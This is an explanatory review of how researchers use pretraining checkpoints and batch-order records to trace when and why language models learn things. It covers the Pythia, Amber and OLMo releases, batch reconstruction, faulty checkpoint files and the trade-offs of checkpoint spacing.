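# Tracing what language models learn during pretraining with frequent checkpoints and a record of batch order

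## What checkpoints and a record of batch order make it possible to ask

A language model starts as a network of random weights, the adjustable numbers that turn input text into a prediction. It acquires most of its knowledge of language and the world during pretraining, the first and longest phase of training, in which it trains on hundreds of billions of words or more. During pretraining, developers can save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, which researchers can test just like the finished model. Developers can also record the batch order, meaning which text the model trained on at each point. With both, a researcher can ask what changed between two checkpoints and what text the model trained on in between.

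Most research examines only the finished model. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that a finished model is a snapshot of a process, and that a science of AI should explain why behaviours emerge as well as describe them. Naomi Saphra, who co-wrote that paper, had already made the case with an analogy to biology in *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023). Animals have organs that lost their function long ago, and a network may have structures that served some purpose early in training but no longer do. Someone who examines only the finished model can easily mistake such a leftover for a working part.

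### How pretraining works

Text reaches the model as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. At each position in a text, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and training raises the probability of the token that does come next. The usual score is the log-likelihood, which is the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the real text. A token with probability 0.02 scores about −3.9 and one with probability 0.6 scores about −0.5, so higher is better. Researchers often report the same information as loss (the average log-likelihood per token with its sign reversed) or perplexity (the exponential of the loss), and for both of these lower is better.

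A batch is the set of sequences a model processes before its weights change, and a training step is one such change. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes a family of open models of the same name. Each model trained for 143,000 steps on batches of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, which is about 2.1 million tokens per batch and about 300 billion in total.

Within a step, the training algorithm first computes the gradient, which gives, for every weight, how fast the loss on the batch would rise if that weight increased slightly. It then moves the weights the other way. Most of the complication lies in how far. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, write out the update for AdamW, a common training algorithm. Without their term for capping very large gradients, it amounts to this:

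$$m_{s+1} = \beta_1 m_s + (1-\beta_1)\,g_s \qquad v_{s+1} = \beta_2 v_s + (1-\beta_2)\,g_s^2$$

$$\theta_{s+1} = \theta_s - \alpha_s\left(\frac{\hat m_{s+1}}{\sqrt{\hat v_{s+1}}+\epsilon} + \lambda\,\theta_s\right)$$

Here θ stands for the weights, *s* for the step and *g* for the gradient on the current batch. The learning rate α sets the size of the update. Developers usually raise it at the start of training and then lower it; in the Pythia runs it fell to a tenth of its peak. The quantities *m* and *v* are running averages of recent gradients and of their squares, and the hats mark a correction for the first steps, when the averages cover only a few gradients. The constant ε prevents division by zero, and λ pulls every weight slightly towards zero.

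The two running averages make up the optimizer state, which matters when a researcher tries to connect a change in the model to a text. Pythia's developers set β₁ to 0.9, so a batch's gradient is multiplied by 0.1 when it enters the average of past gradients, and its contribution shrinks by a tenth at every later step. A batch therefore keeps affecting the model's weights for tens of steps after the model reads it, which is short compared with the 1,000 steps between checkpoints. But a researcher who restarts training from saved weights without the averages will not reproduce the original updates at first. Eichin and colleagues also lacked the optimizer states for their Pythia checkpoints, so they left the average of past gradients out of their calculation and estimated the average of squared gradients from samples of training text.

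The last term is the seed, a number that fixes the random choices in a run, such as the initial weights and the shuffling of the data. Two runs with different seeds give different models even if everything else is the same, and it is hard to predict how different they will be. *Subspace Chronicles* (Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues, 2023) compared how versions of the language model BERT represented linguistic information internally. Versions with the same initial weights but slightly different training text resembled each other more than versions with the same training text but different initial weights.

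### One fact and four kinds of access

Suppose that the Orrendal Bridge crosses a river called the Vesk (both are invented). A researcher tests whether a model has learned this by giving it the words "The Orrendal Bridge crosses the river" and measuring the probability that "Vesk" comes next.

A researcher who has only the finished model might find that it gives a fact a probability of 0.7 and conclude that it knows the fact. The researcher can't tell from that probability whether the model learned the fact in the first days of training or the last, or whether it learned it from one encyclopedia article or a hundred forum posts.

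Now suppose that the developers saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. The probability of "Vesk" stays below 0.01 up to step 41,000 and stands at 0.55 at step 42,000. The model acquired the fact somewhere in that interval. (Real curves are seldom this obliging.)

With the batch order, the researcher can search the text the model was trained on between steps 41,000 and 42,000, which is 1,024,000 sequences at Pythia's batch size. Suppose nine of these sequences mention both the bridge and the river, as do fourteen of the 42 million before step 41,000 and sixty after step 42,000. A batch order is most reliable for ruling text out. Here, the researcher can discard the last sixty as an explanation of the rise, because the model had not yet been trained on them when its answer changed.

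The search leaves twenty-three candidates. The model may have learned most of what it needed from the fourteen sequences before the interval, even though the nine inside it are the more obvious explanation. The search may also have missed relevant sequences, such as a page about the Vesk that describes the bridge without naming it, or included irrelevant ones. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rewriting History* that a document can contain both "Paris" and "France" without ever stating that one is the capital of the other.

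To find out whether the nine sequences mattered, the researcher has to go back to the checkpoint at step 41,000, restore the optimizer state, replace the nine with unrelated text and train to step 42,000 again, keeping the other 1,023,991 sequences in their original order. If the probability of "Vesk" stays near 0.01, the rise depended on the nine sequences. If it reaches 0.5 anyway, they hardly mattered. If it reaches 0.25, they caused only part of the rise.

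### When, what preceded and what caused

The example distinguishes three questions: when a model learned something, which text preceded the change, and which text caused it. People often mistake an answer to one for an answer to the next.

Checkpoints show when a model learned something, to within the interval between them. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) uses 100 pretraining checkpoints about 14,000 steps apart, so it can date the acquisition of a fact only to within that interval. The date also depends on how learning is measured. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) followed 91 simple tasks through the training of several open model families and dated each task to the first checkpoint at which accuracy passed a fixed threshold. By this measure, different models learned the tasks in much the same order, with an average rank correlation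 of 0.81 (1 would mean identical orders). The agreement did not hold when they instead dated each task to the point where a model reached a given fraction of its own best score. There may also be no single date. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) notes that a model may answer a question correctly at one point and wrongly after more training, so it treats recall as a curve over the number of times the fact has appeared in training.

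To ask what preceded a change, a researcher also needs the batch order. In an early demonstration, Biderman and colleagues estimated how often each number had occurred in the training text up to successive Pythia checkpoints, and compared this with the model's accuracy on multiplication problems containing that number. In the largest model, with four worked examples in the prompt, the gap in accuracy between the most and least frequent tenth of numbers grew from about 13 percentage points at step 13,000 to about 76 by the end of training. This finding links the model's accuracy at each stage to the text it had been trained on by then, which no study of the finished model could do. The link is still a correlation, and common numbers may well be easier to multiply for reasons other than their frequency, since many of them are small or round.

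Searching the training text without a record of batch order establishes less. OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, takes a passage that a model has written and finds word-for-word matches in the model's 4.6 trillion tokens of training data, in under five seconds on average. The matches can come from any stage of training. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, warn users not to assume that the retrieved documents had a causal effect on the output. The same warning applies to documents found between the two checkpoints where a behaviour changed. The model reads a vast amount of text in that interval, nearly all of it unrelated to the behaviour, so a document's presence there doesn't show that it contributed to the change.

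The causal question calls for an intervention, as Saphra argues in her essay ("Causal claims require interventions!"). Nadkarni and colleagues consider a property of the training data a cause of a behaviour if changing that property in a controlled way measurably changes the behaviour. The property need not be the only cause, and changing it need not eliminate the behaviour. This definition fits their results. When they removed every document in the interval that mentioned both of the names involved in a fact, models still learned many facts, though fewer than before.

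Under this definition, testing documents one at a time can fail to identify any cause. If a model is trained on forty documents that all state the same fact, removing any one of them may change nothing, while removing all forty prevents the model from learning it. Each intervention tests one particular set of documents at one point in training, so researchers already need a hypothesis about which documents matter when they choose the set. Because each test requires additional training, researchers also use gradients to estimate influence, the effect that removing a training example would have. These estimates can suggest which documents to remove, but they rely on approximations that researchers can check only by rerunning the training without those documents.

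### Studies before 2023

Researchers began studying when models learn things well before they had the records needed to study the other two questions. In 2019 Saphra and Adam Lopez followed a small language model of an older type through training and found that it learned parts of speech before topics. In *Pretrained Language Model Embryology*, Chiang, Huang and Lee (2020) studied ALBERT, a transformer, the type of model that now dominates the field. They noted that hardly anyone had studied what happens during pretraining, and found that ALBERT's knowledge grew unevenly and did not always increase with more training.

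The main obstacle was getting checkpoints. To find out when the model RoBERTa acquires different kinds of knowledge, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Probing Across Time*, had to repeat its pretraining themselves, with a substitute for one news collection they could not obtain. This gave them about 62 checkpoints. On one set of grammatical tests, 97% of the improvement came within the first fifth of training. On most tests of facts and common sense, the model needed more than half of training to get within 3% of its best score. The team shuffled the data before every pass to spread text relevant to the tests evenly over the batches. This suited their purpose because it kept the order of the text from distorting the timing, but it also shows that they were not asking which text caused a change.

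Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (Stanford CRFM, 2021) trained ten small models, five seeds at each of two sizes, and saved 610 checkpoints from every run. The full set took up 22 terabytes and was expensive to host, so the first public release contained only a small part of it. The team offered to share the rest with anyone who asked, possibly by mailing hard drives.

Access to the checkpoints of large models depended on their developers. In *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022) studied Meta's OPT models, which have up to 175 billion parameters (weights), using checkpoints from OPT's developers. They found that models of different sizes learn much the same things in the same order. Outsiders could not extend the work because Meta had published few of the checkpoints and none of the training data.

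The Pythia paper, by Biderman and colleagues, surveyed the available model families and counted the public checkpoints of the model with the fewest in each family. OPT had two, BLOOM eight and GPT-Neo thirty. BLOOM came closest to having a known batch order, but when training failed, its developers rewound and skipped the offending text without documenting what they skipped. The Pythia paper set an explicit requirement that researchers be able to connect every checkpoint with the exact data the model had seen up to that point. It released 154 checkpoints for each model and a script that reconstructs the contents of every batch.

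## Choosing a model with usable records and rebuilding its batches

Most developers who release a language model leave out the records that this work needs. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) checked the documentation of 41 releases from 17 model families against 24 criteria from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores how much AI developers disclose. One criterion, data replicability, requires that an outsider could reassemble the training data from the developer's description. All 14 releases that they class as open-source met it, but none of the 27 that they class as open-weight did, a group that includes every Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek, Gemma and Mistral model in the sample.

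The split partly reflects how Islam and Zaman classified the releases, since they considered the availability of training data when deciding which were open-source. Their sample, for which the search closed on 29 August 2026, may also lean towards well-documented models, because nearly every entry needed a technical report. A developer meets the criterion by listing all the public data and all the data available from third parties, with directions for obtaining both. A release could meet it without intermediate checkpoints or a record of batch order, both of which tracing needs, so at most 14 releases in the sample are usable, and there may well be fewer.

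### What a release has to contain

Besides checkpoints, a usable release contains the training text, the shuffle order, and the code and settings that turned the two into batches. The text should be stored as the actual sequence of token numbers. Someone who re-tokenises the original documents may join them slightly differently, and one extra token shifts the boundary of every later sequence. EleutherAI, the research group behind Pythia, advises people to download its tokenised files for this reason. The advice appears in the project's instructions, as copied in March 2025 by ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software.

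Retraining from a checkpoint also requires the optimizer state, the position in the learning-rate schedule and the state of the random number generators. Developers often omit the optimizer state because it adds two numbers for every weight. This roughly triples the size of a checkpoint, and increases it further if they store those numbers at higher precision than the weights.

Logs of the loss at each step are easy to overlook, but they take up almost no space and are often the simplest way to discover that something else in the release is wrong, since a restart or a failed batch tends to show up in them.

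### How the main releases compare

LLM360, which came after Pythia, is a project to publish everything about a model's training. *LLM360* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2023) describes the project's first two models, which each have 6.7 billion parameters. Amber trained on English text, and CrystalCoder (or Crystal) trained on English and code. The project later added K2, a larger model. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the OLMo family. OLMo 3 is the newest version that Islam and Zaman scored.

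All the releases in the table come with training code. "Not checked" means that Islam and Zaman's criteria don't cover the point, and "policy" means that LLM360 commits to publishing the item for all its models.

| Release | Checkpoints | Optimizer states | Training text and order | Loss logs | Disclosure score (of 24) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 154 per model | Final step documented; many others now online | Tokenised, shuffled files and a tool for reading any batch | Public, except for the two smallest models | 17 |
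| Amber | 360 | Never saved | 360 chunks, of which four skipped and four repeated | Public | 17 |
| CrystalCoder | 143 | Listed as released | Preprocessed text and mixing scripts, in three stages | Public | Not scored |
| K2 and K2 V2 | Policy | Policy | Sources listed; order not checked | Policy | 17 and 15 |
| OLMo 1, 2 and 3 | Not checked | Not checked | Sources listed; order not checked | Not checked | 15, 17 and 17 |

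The disclosure score is a poor guide to whether a model is usable for this purpose. Amber and Pythia both score 17, although nobody can restore Amber's optimizer state. OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 also have equal scores, but OLMo 3 gained credit on three criteria that OLMo 2 had missed, including the breakdown of its data by domain, and lost credit on three others, including the compute used in the final run. Islam and Zaman warn that a description of one version's data may not apply to later versions in the same family. Anyone choosing K2 or OLMo should therefore check that the exact version's repository contains the checkpoints and the shuffle order before planning a study.

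The developers' own tables need checking too. Liu and colleagues mark Amber's optimizer states as available in their comparison of open models, and list them in their conclusion among the things they released. But in their account of problems during training, they report that they never managed to save the states. The same comparison marks BLOOM's data order as available, despite its undocumented gaps.

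Pythia is still the easiest place to start, but its models are old and were trained on only 300 billion tokens, compared with 1.26 trillion for the newer Amber. Liu and colleagues also note that Pythia does not reflect the newer practice of training on language and code in different stages. Amber outperforms the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model on public benchmarks with little more than half as many parameters.

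Pythia is better for controlled comparisons. It has two sets of models, one trained on the full training collection and one on a deduplicated copy. Within each set, eight sizes were trained on the same batches in the same order, so a difference between sizes cannot come from the text. The control is imperfect for the two largest models. According to *Pythia: what the released paths let us see*, an unsigned note from 2026, their initial random weights were scaled or distributed differently because their configuration files omitted a setting. For each of the five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, EleutherAI has also trained nine more runs with different seeds, and its *PolyPythias* collection includes training-data information for each seed.

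Amber and CrystalCoder differ in how their data changes over time. Amber's developers shuffled all their sources together and then cut the data into 360 equal chunks, so the mixture stays roughly constant during training. CrystalCoder first trained on 345 billion tokens of general text. Its second stage of 927 billion tokens combined more general text with two passes over a collection of code. The last 110 billion or so tokens were mostly Python and web code. If a behaviour appears just after the first 345 billion tokens, the added code is an obvious possible cause, but the whole mixture changed at that point, so we can't identify the cause from the timing alone.

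Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) provide a smaller option for comparing kinds of network. For *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, they trained a transformer and two other types of language model with six seeds each. For a given seed, all three types read the same sequences at the same steps. They released 73 checkpoints per run, but each run lasts only 4,000 steps.

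Disk space may determine which model to use. Wang, Tang and Qi (2026), in *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics*, stored all 154 checkpoints of several Pythia models. These took up 24 gigabytes for the 70-million-parameter model and 436 gigabytes for the 1.4-billion-parameter model. Rebuilding the exact order of the training text takes hundreds of gigabytes more.

### From a step number to a document

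Pythia's training text comes from the Pile, a public collection of mostly English documents. EleutherAI supplies it as a .bin file of token numbers and an .idx index. The files come in pieces because of their size. A researcher downloads the pieces, runs a supplied script that compares their checksums with the correct values to catch damage that could otherwise go unnoticed, and joins them with another script. EleutherAI's instructions allow more than a day for joining the training files of the deduplicated Pile.

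The next step is to understand how documents became sequences. Documents vary in length, but every Pythia sequence has 2,048 tokens. Developers usually make sequences of equal length by packing, which means joining the documents end to end and cutting the resulting stream at regular intervals. One sequence may contain the last third of a court ruling followed by two recipes. A document of 5,000 tokens extends over three or four sequences.

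Shuffling can happen before packing, after it, or both. GPT-NeoX, the library used to train Pythia, can shuffle whole documents and then shuffle the packed sequences. EleutherAI distributes a preshuffled version of the Pile as one continuous stream without recorded document boundaries, so the document-level shuffle has no effect on it.

With packed text and a shuffle index, finding any sequence is simple arithmetic. Number the batches *b* from 0 and the rows *r* within a batch from 0 to 1,023. Then

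$$p = 1024\,b + r \qquad\qquad j = \pi(p)$$

Here *p* is the sequence's position in the training order. The shuffle index π gives *j*, the sequence's number in the packed stream, and its text begins at token 2,048 × *j*. If no shuffle follows packing, *j* equals *p*.

It is easy to be off by one here because the checkpoint at step 0 precedes all training, so the checkpoint at step *s* has been trained on batches 0 to *s* − 1. In the invented Orrendal Bridge example, the model learned about the bridge between steps 41,000 and 42,000. That interval covers batches 41,000 to 41,999, or positions 41,984,000 to 43,007,999. Each batch has 1,024 × 2,048 = 2,097,152 tokens, so the interval's 1,000 batches contain 2,097,152,000 tokens, or about 2.1 billion.

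Suppose one of the nine sequences about the bridge is at position 42,500,000. Dividing by 1,024 gives batch 41,503 and row 928. The first checkpoint saved after the model trained on this sequence is at step 42,000.

The researcher gives a script called batch_viewer.py a first and a last step, and it saves the batches in that range as token numbers, which the model's tokeniser turns back into text. The preshuffled files have no recorded document boundaries, so the researcher has to match passages of the decoded text against the original Pile to find the documents they came from.

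If the developer shuffled the sequences after packing, parts of a long document can end up in batches many thousands of steps apart. For example, the model might read the name of the bridge at step 12,000 and the name of the river at step 90,000. It is therefore safer to record a step for each sequence than for each document.

Training on the rebuilt order and comparing the result with the published weights is a weaker check of that order than one would expect. *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining*, an undated write-up on a personal website, describes trying this with the 70-million-parameter model. It reports training for 128 steps on three versions of the deduplicated data and measuring cosine similarity to the published checkpoint (1 means that two sets of weights point in exactly the same direction). The preshuffled text scored 0.999869 with the sequences shuffled again and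 0.999866 without. The version that had not been preshuffled scored 0.999771.

The author checked that the first two versions contained different text at the start, and still considered the gap between them insignificant. Two runs can train on quite different batches from the same collection and end up almost equally close to the target. A close match in weights is therefore weak evidence that the batch order is right, and it is better to use the developers' loader with their original settings.

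### Text that the model skipped or read twice

Even with the correct batch order, a researcher can go wrong by assuming that the model read the whole collection once. The standard Pile has 334 billion tokens, but Pythia's training runs stop at 300 billion, so the models trained on it never read about a tenth of it. A count of how often the Pile mentions the Orrendal Bridge would include pages the models never read. Biderman and colleagues urge researchers to count from the supplied data loader instead.

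The deduplicated Pile contains only 207 billion tokens, so the models trained on it started a second pass at around step 98,700 and read roughly 45% of the collection again before training ended. Anyone searching for the first appearance of a fact, or claiming that a model saw a document only once, has to allow for this. Biderman and colleagues suggest studying repetition by comparing checkpoints from just before and just after the second pass begins. In a rebuilt order, repeated text should start to appear at about that point. The second pass may cut the text at different places, so searching for identical passages is safer than searching for identical sequences, which could miss the repetition.

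Amber's record has unplanned gaps. The team skipped four of the 360 data chunks, each about 3.5 billion tokens long, because the loss became "not a number", the value a computer returns for an invalid calculation. They tried these chunks again later, but the failure recurred regardless of how far training had progressed. They used the first four chunks of the sequence instead to finish the learning-rate schedule.

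Amber never completed training on about 14 billion tokens in its published dataset, and it trained on another 14 billion or so twice, at the very beginning and the very end. If a behaviour strengthens in the last four checkpoints, the repetition could be part of the reason. Because of the skipped chunks, a researcher who assumes that chunk *n* comes just before checkpoint *n* could also be wrong from the first skipped chunk onwards, unless the published numbering allows for the gaps. The data files look complete, so researchers would have to look for such irregularities in the report on the model's training problems.

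### Checkpoints that contain the wrong weights

Faults in the weights are harder to anticipate, and Pythia has had several. According to the write-up on the 2.8-billion-parameter model, the files for its standard version were corrupt. In two of the file formats, every checkpoint held the same weights. Anyone testing these checkpoints would easily notice the fault, because the model would seem to have learned everything by the first step and would never change.

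A third format was more dangerous because each checkpoint was a copy of the deduplicated model's checkpoint from the same step, so the learning curve would look normal but belong to another model. According to the write-up, EleutherAI was repairing the files. Researchers can find such copies quickly by comparing checksums between models as well as between steps.

The training data for the deduplicated 2.8-billion model may also be mislabelled. Other researchers had suspected that the model was trained on the standard Pile. To test this, the author restarted training from the model's published starting weights, once on each version of the Pile, and measured the distance from the resulting weights to the published checkpoint. The weights trained on the standard Pile were closer in every comparison. On one set of hardware, the distance was 2.72 for the standard Pile and 3.00 for the deduplicated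 one.

The author then ran the same test on the deduplicated 70-million model, whose label nobody had questioned. Training on the deduplicated Pile came closer to the original weights, with a distance of 113 after 1,000 steps compared with 122 for the standard Pile, as expected if the label was right. This control makes the result more persuasive, though the differences are small and none of the runs reproduced the original weights exactly. The author calls the evidence "convincing but not conclusive". Until the question is settled, it would be unwise to use the model whose label is in doubt to study the effects of deduplication.

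Some faults affect only one checkpoint. Wang and colleagues found that the file for step 116,000 of the one-billion-parameter model contains weights from a different run. The weights at steps 115,000 and 117,000 nearly match each other, but those at step 116,000 match neither. They excluded every measurement that depended on that file. An easy way to find such faults is to compute the distance between each pair of neighbouring checkpoints and look for a point where the weights seem to jump away and come straight back. If a behaviour appears or disappears at a single checkpoint, researchers should check for a faulty file before attributing the change to the model.

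Stanford's GPT-2 runs have similar irregularities. Michaelov and colleagues left out one of the five seeds because of a known issue with its medium-sized model. In another seed, one outlying checkpoint at step 256,000 caused most of the uncertainty in their late results.

The files stored under a repository's name can also change. According to the unsigned note on Pythia, the repositories for the 14-million- and 31-million-parameter models held versions trained on the deduplicated Pile until late February 2026. EleutherAI then moved those versions to new names and put the standard ones in their place. The models trained with nine additional seeds at these sizes had always used the standard Pile, so published comparisons between them and the original models mixed the effect of the seed with the effect of the data. Researchers can guard against such changes by recording the exact revision of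 every file they download.

Step labels caused a similar confusion in the first release of Pythia, now marked "v0". Three of its models were trained with batches twice as large as the others used, for half as many steps. EleutherAI relabelled their checkpoints to match the other models by number of tokens, so the checkpoint labelled step 1000 had received only 500 updates. Calculations that assume batches of 1,024 sequences would give the correct amount of text for these models but double the actual number of updates.

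A researcher can catch some of these errors by measuring a checkpoint's loss on the batches around its supposed step and comparing it with the logged value. But logs can also be incomplete or split across runs. Wang and colleagues had to assemble the log of the 410-million-parameter model from two runs and that of the one-billion-parameter model from three, with the first 2,000 steps missing. The losses agreed closely where the pieces overlapped. The team found no public training logs for the two smallest models.

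### Precision and optimizer states

Computers can store a weight with more or fewer digits. The 32-bit format fp32 keeps about seven significant digits. The 16-bit format fp16 keeps about three and cannot represent a number above 65,504. Another 16-bit format, bf16, covers a much wider range but keeps even fewer digits. EleutherAI trained most Pythia models with a mixture of formats that included fp16. It switched to bf16 for the one-billion-parameter model after that model's loss rose sharply late in training and did not recover.

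Michaelov and colleagues ran all the Pythia models in fp32 because of a known issue with the fp16 precision used in Pythia's training. They cite a 2024 bug report about benchmark tests that gave different results. Running a model in fp32 makes its calculations more exact, though it cannot restore digits that the published weights have lost. Someone comparing small changes in log-likelihood between checkpoints should score a sample of text in both formats, and use fp32 throughout if the scores differ.

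Amber's developers kept the weights in fp32 during training, but an error in their code saved the early checkpoints in bf16, which can change a weight by up to about 0.4%. They later fixed the error. If a researcher measures how far the weights move between checkpoints, part of the movement among the early ones is rounding, so the measured movement could shrink at the fix for reasons unrelated to learning. The rounding may also have affected the model itself, because the developers resumed training from saved checkpoints. Liu and colleagues suspect that it reduced accuracy somewhat.

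Because the optimizer states were missing, the optimizer's running averages started again from zero each time Amber's developers resumed training. Liu and colleagues think this may have caused the numerical failures in the four chunks. Repeating part of Amber's training faithfully would therefore require knowing where every restart happened, as well as which text came next.

More of Pythia's optimizer states are available than its documentation suggests. According to EleutherAI's instructions, only those from the final step can be downloaded, and people who need others should send an email. But according to the unsigned note, by 2026 the repositories also contained many optimizer files from earlier steps, and the ones its writer sampled included the position in the learning-rate schedule and the state of the random number generators. File names and coverage were inconsistent, so a researcher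 should check that every piece is present for the step they need.

Even with all the pieces, training may not continue as it originally did, so the note recommends restoring everything, training for one step, and checking that the loss and the new weights match the original. Pythia's published checkpoints are one step apart only at the start of training. The test is weak there, because retraining the 70-million model on either version of the Pile gave weights at step 2 that were indistinguishable from the published ones. Later in training, the next published weights are hundreds of steps away, so the logged loss is the only original value available to compare after one step.

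## How often to save checkpoints

The spacing of checkpoints determines how precisely a researcher can date a change and how much text they have to search for its cause. In the invented Orrendal Bridge example, checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart, and the interval contained nine relevant sequences. If the developers had saved a checkpoint only every 70,000 steps, and the 83 sequences about the bridge were spread evenly over training, about forty would have fallen in a single interval, among some 72 million others.

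Long intervals also rule out some ways of searching. Nadkarni and colleagues point out that researchers can match documents to a behaviour in many ways when an interval contains a few million documents, but can do little more than search for words when it contains billions.

Researchers don't have to test every checkpoint that developers save. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) used ten checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B, each after roughly 2.5 times as much training as the one before. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) took one measurement at 20 checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B and another at five. Researchers can test more of the saved checkpoints later, but if a checkpoint was never saved, they can only recreate it approximately by retraining.

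### Even, doubling and widening gaps

Evenly spaced checkpoints have the same amount of training text between them. Pythia's regular checkpoints are 2.1 billion tokens apart. Amber's are about 3.5 billion tokens apart, or roughly 760 steps, each of which covers more text than a Pythia step. Even spacing suits questions about particular text, such as how well a model remembers each successive chunk, and researchers can date late changes as precisely as early ones. But a model can change a lot before the first regular checkpoint.

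Logarithmic spacing puts each checkpoint at a fixed multiple of the previous step. Pythia's developers used it for the start of training, saving at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512. These ten checkpoints cover less than 0.4% of training and take up about 6% of the storage. They are useful for finding the order in which early abilities appear. Late in training, a doubling schedule would be nearly useless for finding what caused a change in the model, because its last interval can contain half of the training text.

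Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, wanted smoother changes between checkpoints than such mixed schedules give. They made the gap *s* grow in proportion to the number of steps *t* already completed:

$$s(t) = s_0 + \frac{s_1 - s_0}{t_1}\,t$$

Here *s*₀ is the gap at the start and *s*₁ the gap at the final step, *t*₁. The number of checkpoints per step is 1/*s*(*t*). Adding this up from the start of training and solving for the step gives the position of checkpoint *n*:

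$$t_n = \frac{s_0 t_1}{s_1 - s_0}\left(e^{\,n(s_1 - s_0)/t_1} - 1\right)$$

In one schedule, the gap between checkpoints grew from 100 steps to 25,000 over a million steps. The first checkpoints after step 0 were at steps 101 and 205, and there were 222 in all, including step 0. Late in training, each gap was about 2.5% of the steps already completed. This schedule suits researchers who want a learning curve for the whole run and don't know when the changes they care about will happen. It is less suited to searching for the training text behind a change, because 25,000 steps at Pythia's batch size would contain 52 billion tokens.

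The table compares these schedules with those of two newer releases. The checkpoint spacing for the newer releases comes from *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), a study of how representations of character traits develop.

| Run | First gap (tokens) | Last gap (tokens) | Last gap as share of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 2.1 million | 2.1 billion | 0.7% |
| Amber | 3.5 billion | 3.5 billion | 0.3% |
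| OLMo 3 7B | About 4 billion | About 4 billion | Under 0.1% |
| Apertus-8B | About 210 billion | About 210 billion | 1.4% |
| Chang and colleagues | 3.3 million | 0.8 billion | 2.5% |
| Doubling throughout, at Pythia's length | 2.1 million | Up to 150 billion | Up to 50% |

By its first checkpoint after the start of training, Apertus-8B had trained on 70% as much text as a Pythia model does in its whole run. Anything that forms in the first 100 billion tokens will therefore appear to have been there from the beginning. The checkpoints look reasonably frequent only as a share of the full run of 15 trillion tokens.

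Developers should also save a checkpoint just before and just after any planned change in the data or the learning-rate schedule, so that little else differs between the two. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) selected OLMo 3 checkpoints in a similar way. It used checkpoints at doubling step numbers up to 1,024,000, then narrowed the gaps to 1,000 steps or less at the end of the first training stage.

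### What the storage costs

A model with 7 billion parameters takes up 14 GB if each weight is stored in two bytes. The full state needed to resume training has three four-byte numbers per parameter (the weight and the optimizer's two averages), or 84 GB. At these sizes, 360 checkpoints, the number in Amber's release, would take up about 5 TB for the weights alone or 30 TB for the full state. Saving a checkpoint every 1,000 steps in a run as long as OLMo 3 7B's first stage, which had 1.4 million steps, would take about 20 TB for the weights alone or 119 TB for the full state.

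A sensible compromise is to save the weights at every checkpoint and the full state at every tenth, which brings the total for 360 checkpoints to about 7.6 TB. Resuming from a point without a full state then means retraining from the last full state, at most ten intervals earlier. Liu and colleagues trained Amber at about 582,000 tokens per second on 224 processors, so one interval took about 100 minutes and ten would take nearly 17 hours. That much retraining is expensive for an outside researcher, but few will need to do it.

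Extra checkpoints at the start take up little storage by comparison. Saving the weights every 100 steps for the first 2% of a run like Amber's would add about 55 checkpoints, totaling about 0.8 TB.

### What sparse checkpoints missed in OLMo 1B

*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, June 2026) shows how much can happen between two checkpoints. It follows the development of attention heads, the parts of a transformer that draw information from earlier tokens in the text. Many heads in a trained model, called attention sinks, put most of their attention on the first token, whatever it is. When a token appears for a second time, induction heads attend to what followed it the first time, which helps the model continue a repeated passage.

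Xu compared three models that use about a billion parameters for each token: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B (older than OLMo 2 1B) and OLMoE 1B-7B. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only some of its 7 billion parameters at a time. The paper describes ten logarithmically spaced checkpoints per model but lists only nine, nine and eight.

At each checkpoint, the model processed 2,000 sequences of random tokens in which token B followed token A, and A then appeared again. For every head, Xu divided the attention on a target position by the attention on other positions. A head counted as a sink if the first token was its strongest target and the ratio was at least 30. It counted as an induction head if the ratio for B was at least 50.

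In OLMo 1B, 19 of the 256 heads (7%) were sinks at 117 billion tokens, and 180 (70%) were at 264 billion. Xu's paper calls this a sharp phase transition between "adjacent published checkpoints". But *Model Card for OLMo 1B July 2024* (2024), from the Allen Institute for AI, announces checkpoints every 1,000 steps. If the institute released them as planned, there are 69 others between the two that Xu used.

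The interval spans 70,000 steps and 147 billion tokens, about half the tokens in a Pythia model's entire training run. A steady rise would have added about 0.9 percentage points every 1,000 steps, which is too gradual to call a phase transition. But all 161 heads could also have changed within a single stretch of 1,000 steps. The two measurements are consistent with either possibility, and Xu acknowledges that the transition could be sharper or smoother than it looks.

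The share of sinks rose more gradually in the other two models, from 11% at 6 billion tokens to 58% at 300 billion in Pythia, and from 4% at 20 billion to 76% at 5.1 trillion in OLMoE. Xu attributes the contrast between OLMo and OLMoE to their architectures, reasoning that both trained on the same dataset, DCLM. But according to AI2's model card, OLMo 1B trained on a different dataset, Dolma 1.7. If the contrast would still appear with more frequent checkpoints, the difference in data could explain it equally well. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) found that in another model of this size, the sink had not fully formed at 20 billion tokens but was clearly visible at 100 billion.

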